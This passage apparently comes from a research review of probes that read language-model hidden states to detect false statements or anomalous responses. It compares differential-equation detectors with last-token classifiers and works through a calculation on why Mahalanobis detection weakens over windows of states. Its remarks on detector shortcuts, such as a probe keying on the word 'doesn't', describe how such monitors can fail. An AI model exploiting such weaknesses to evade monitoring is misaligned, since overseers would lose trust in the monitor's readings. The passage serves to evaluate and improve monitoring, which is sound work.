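
In the other two versions, the hidden states affect only the starting point z(0). The ordinary version replaces dY(s) with ds, so z changes according to a fixed rule as time passes. The stochastic version adds random noise to that rule.

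The main tests used four sets of short statements, in which true and false versions differ by only a few words, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Averaging the published AUROCs over the four sets and six language models gives:

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Classifier on the last token | 0.618 |
| Ordinary differential equation | 0.703 |
| Controlled differential equation | 0.759 |
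| Stochastic differential equation | 0.760 |

All three versions clearly beat the last-token classifier. But the controlled version, which follows the states, did no better than the stochastic one, which doesn't follow them after the starting point. The improvement therefore can't be credited to following the states. It may come from the information that goes into the starting point, or from the larger networks. These have 8 or 10 layers for f, while the last-token classifier has three hidden layers.

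The paper doesn't compare the method with a mean or maximum over all the tokens, which is the obvious alternative when the revealing words are in the middle of a sentence. Also, if many of the false statements contain an added negation, as in the example, a detector could score well partly by responding to the word "doesn't".

On question-answering datasets, the researchers chose right and wrong answers worded as differently as possible, and the advantage mostly shrank. On TruthfulQA, the last-token classifier averaged 0.857 and the controlled version 0.860. The last token seems to have been a poor choice mainly for the statements designed to end alike.

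### Why a gain with labels may not carry over

All these detectors learned from labelled examples of both classes. Their results may not hold for a detector that learns only from normal responses, because a network uses labels to learn which patterns of order matter. Without labels, it treats every unusual pattern as suspicious, and sequences can be unusual in far more ways than single states can.

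A calculation shows how the same information can help one kind of detector and hurt the other. Suppose a single hidden state, reduced to 64 independent dimensions with variance 1, is shifted in anomalous responses by a total of 2 standard deviations. A window of 16 such states has 1,024 dimensions. Suppose it contains twice as much evidence, in the sense that the squared size of the shift is 8 instead of 4. The approximate AUROCs are:

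| Detector | One state | Window of 16 states |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal linear classifier, trained with labels | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Mahalanobis distance, normal data only | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The classifier uses only the direction in which the anomalies differ, so it improves with more evidence. Mahalanobis distance adds up the deviations in all 1,024 dimensions, and the extra random variation outweighs the extra evidence. Compressing the window first could avoid this, but only if it happens to keep the direction the classifier uses.

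The shuffle test would also work for detectors trained on normal data. For the sequence autoencoders described earlier, one copy would train on normal hidden states in order and an identical copy would train on the same states shuffled. Both would then score the same held-out normal responses and anomalies, in order for the first copy and shuffled for the second. The ordered copy would probably have lower reconstruction errors on normal text because neighbouring states are related, but it would be a better detector only if it also separated normal and anomalous scores more widely than the shuffled copy.
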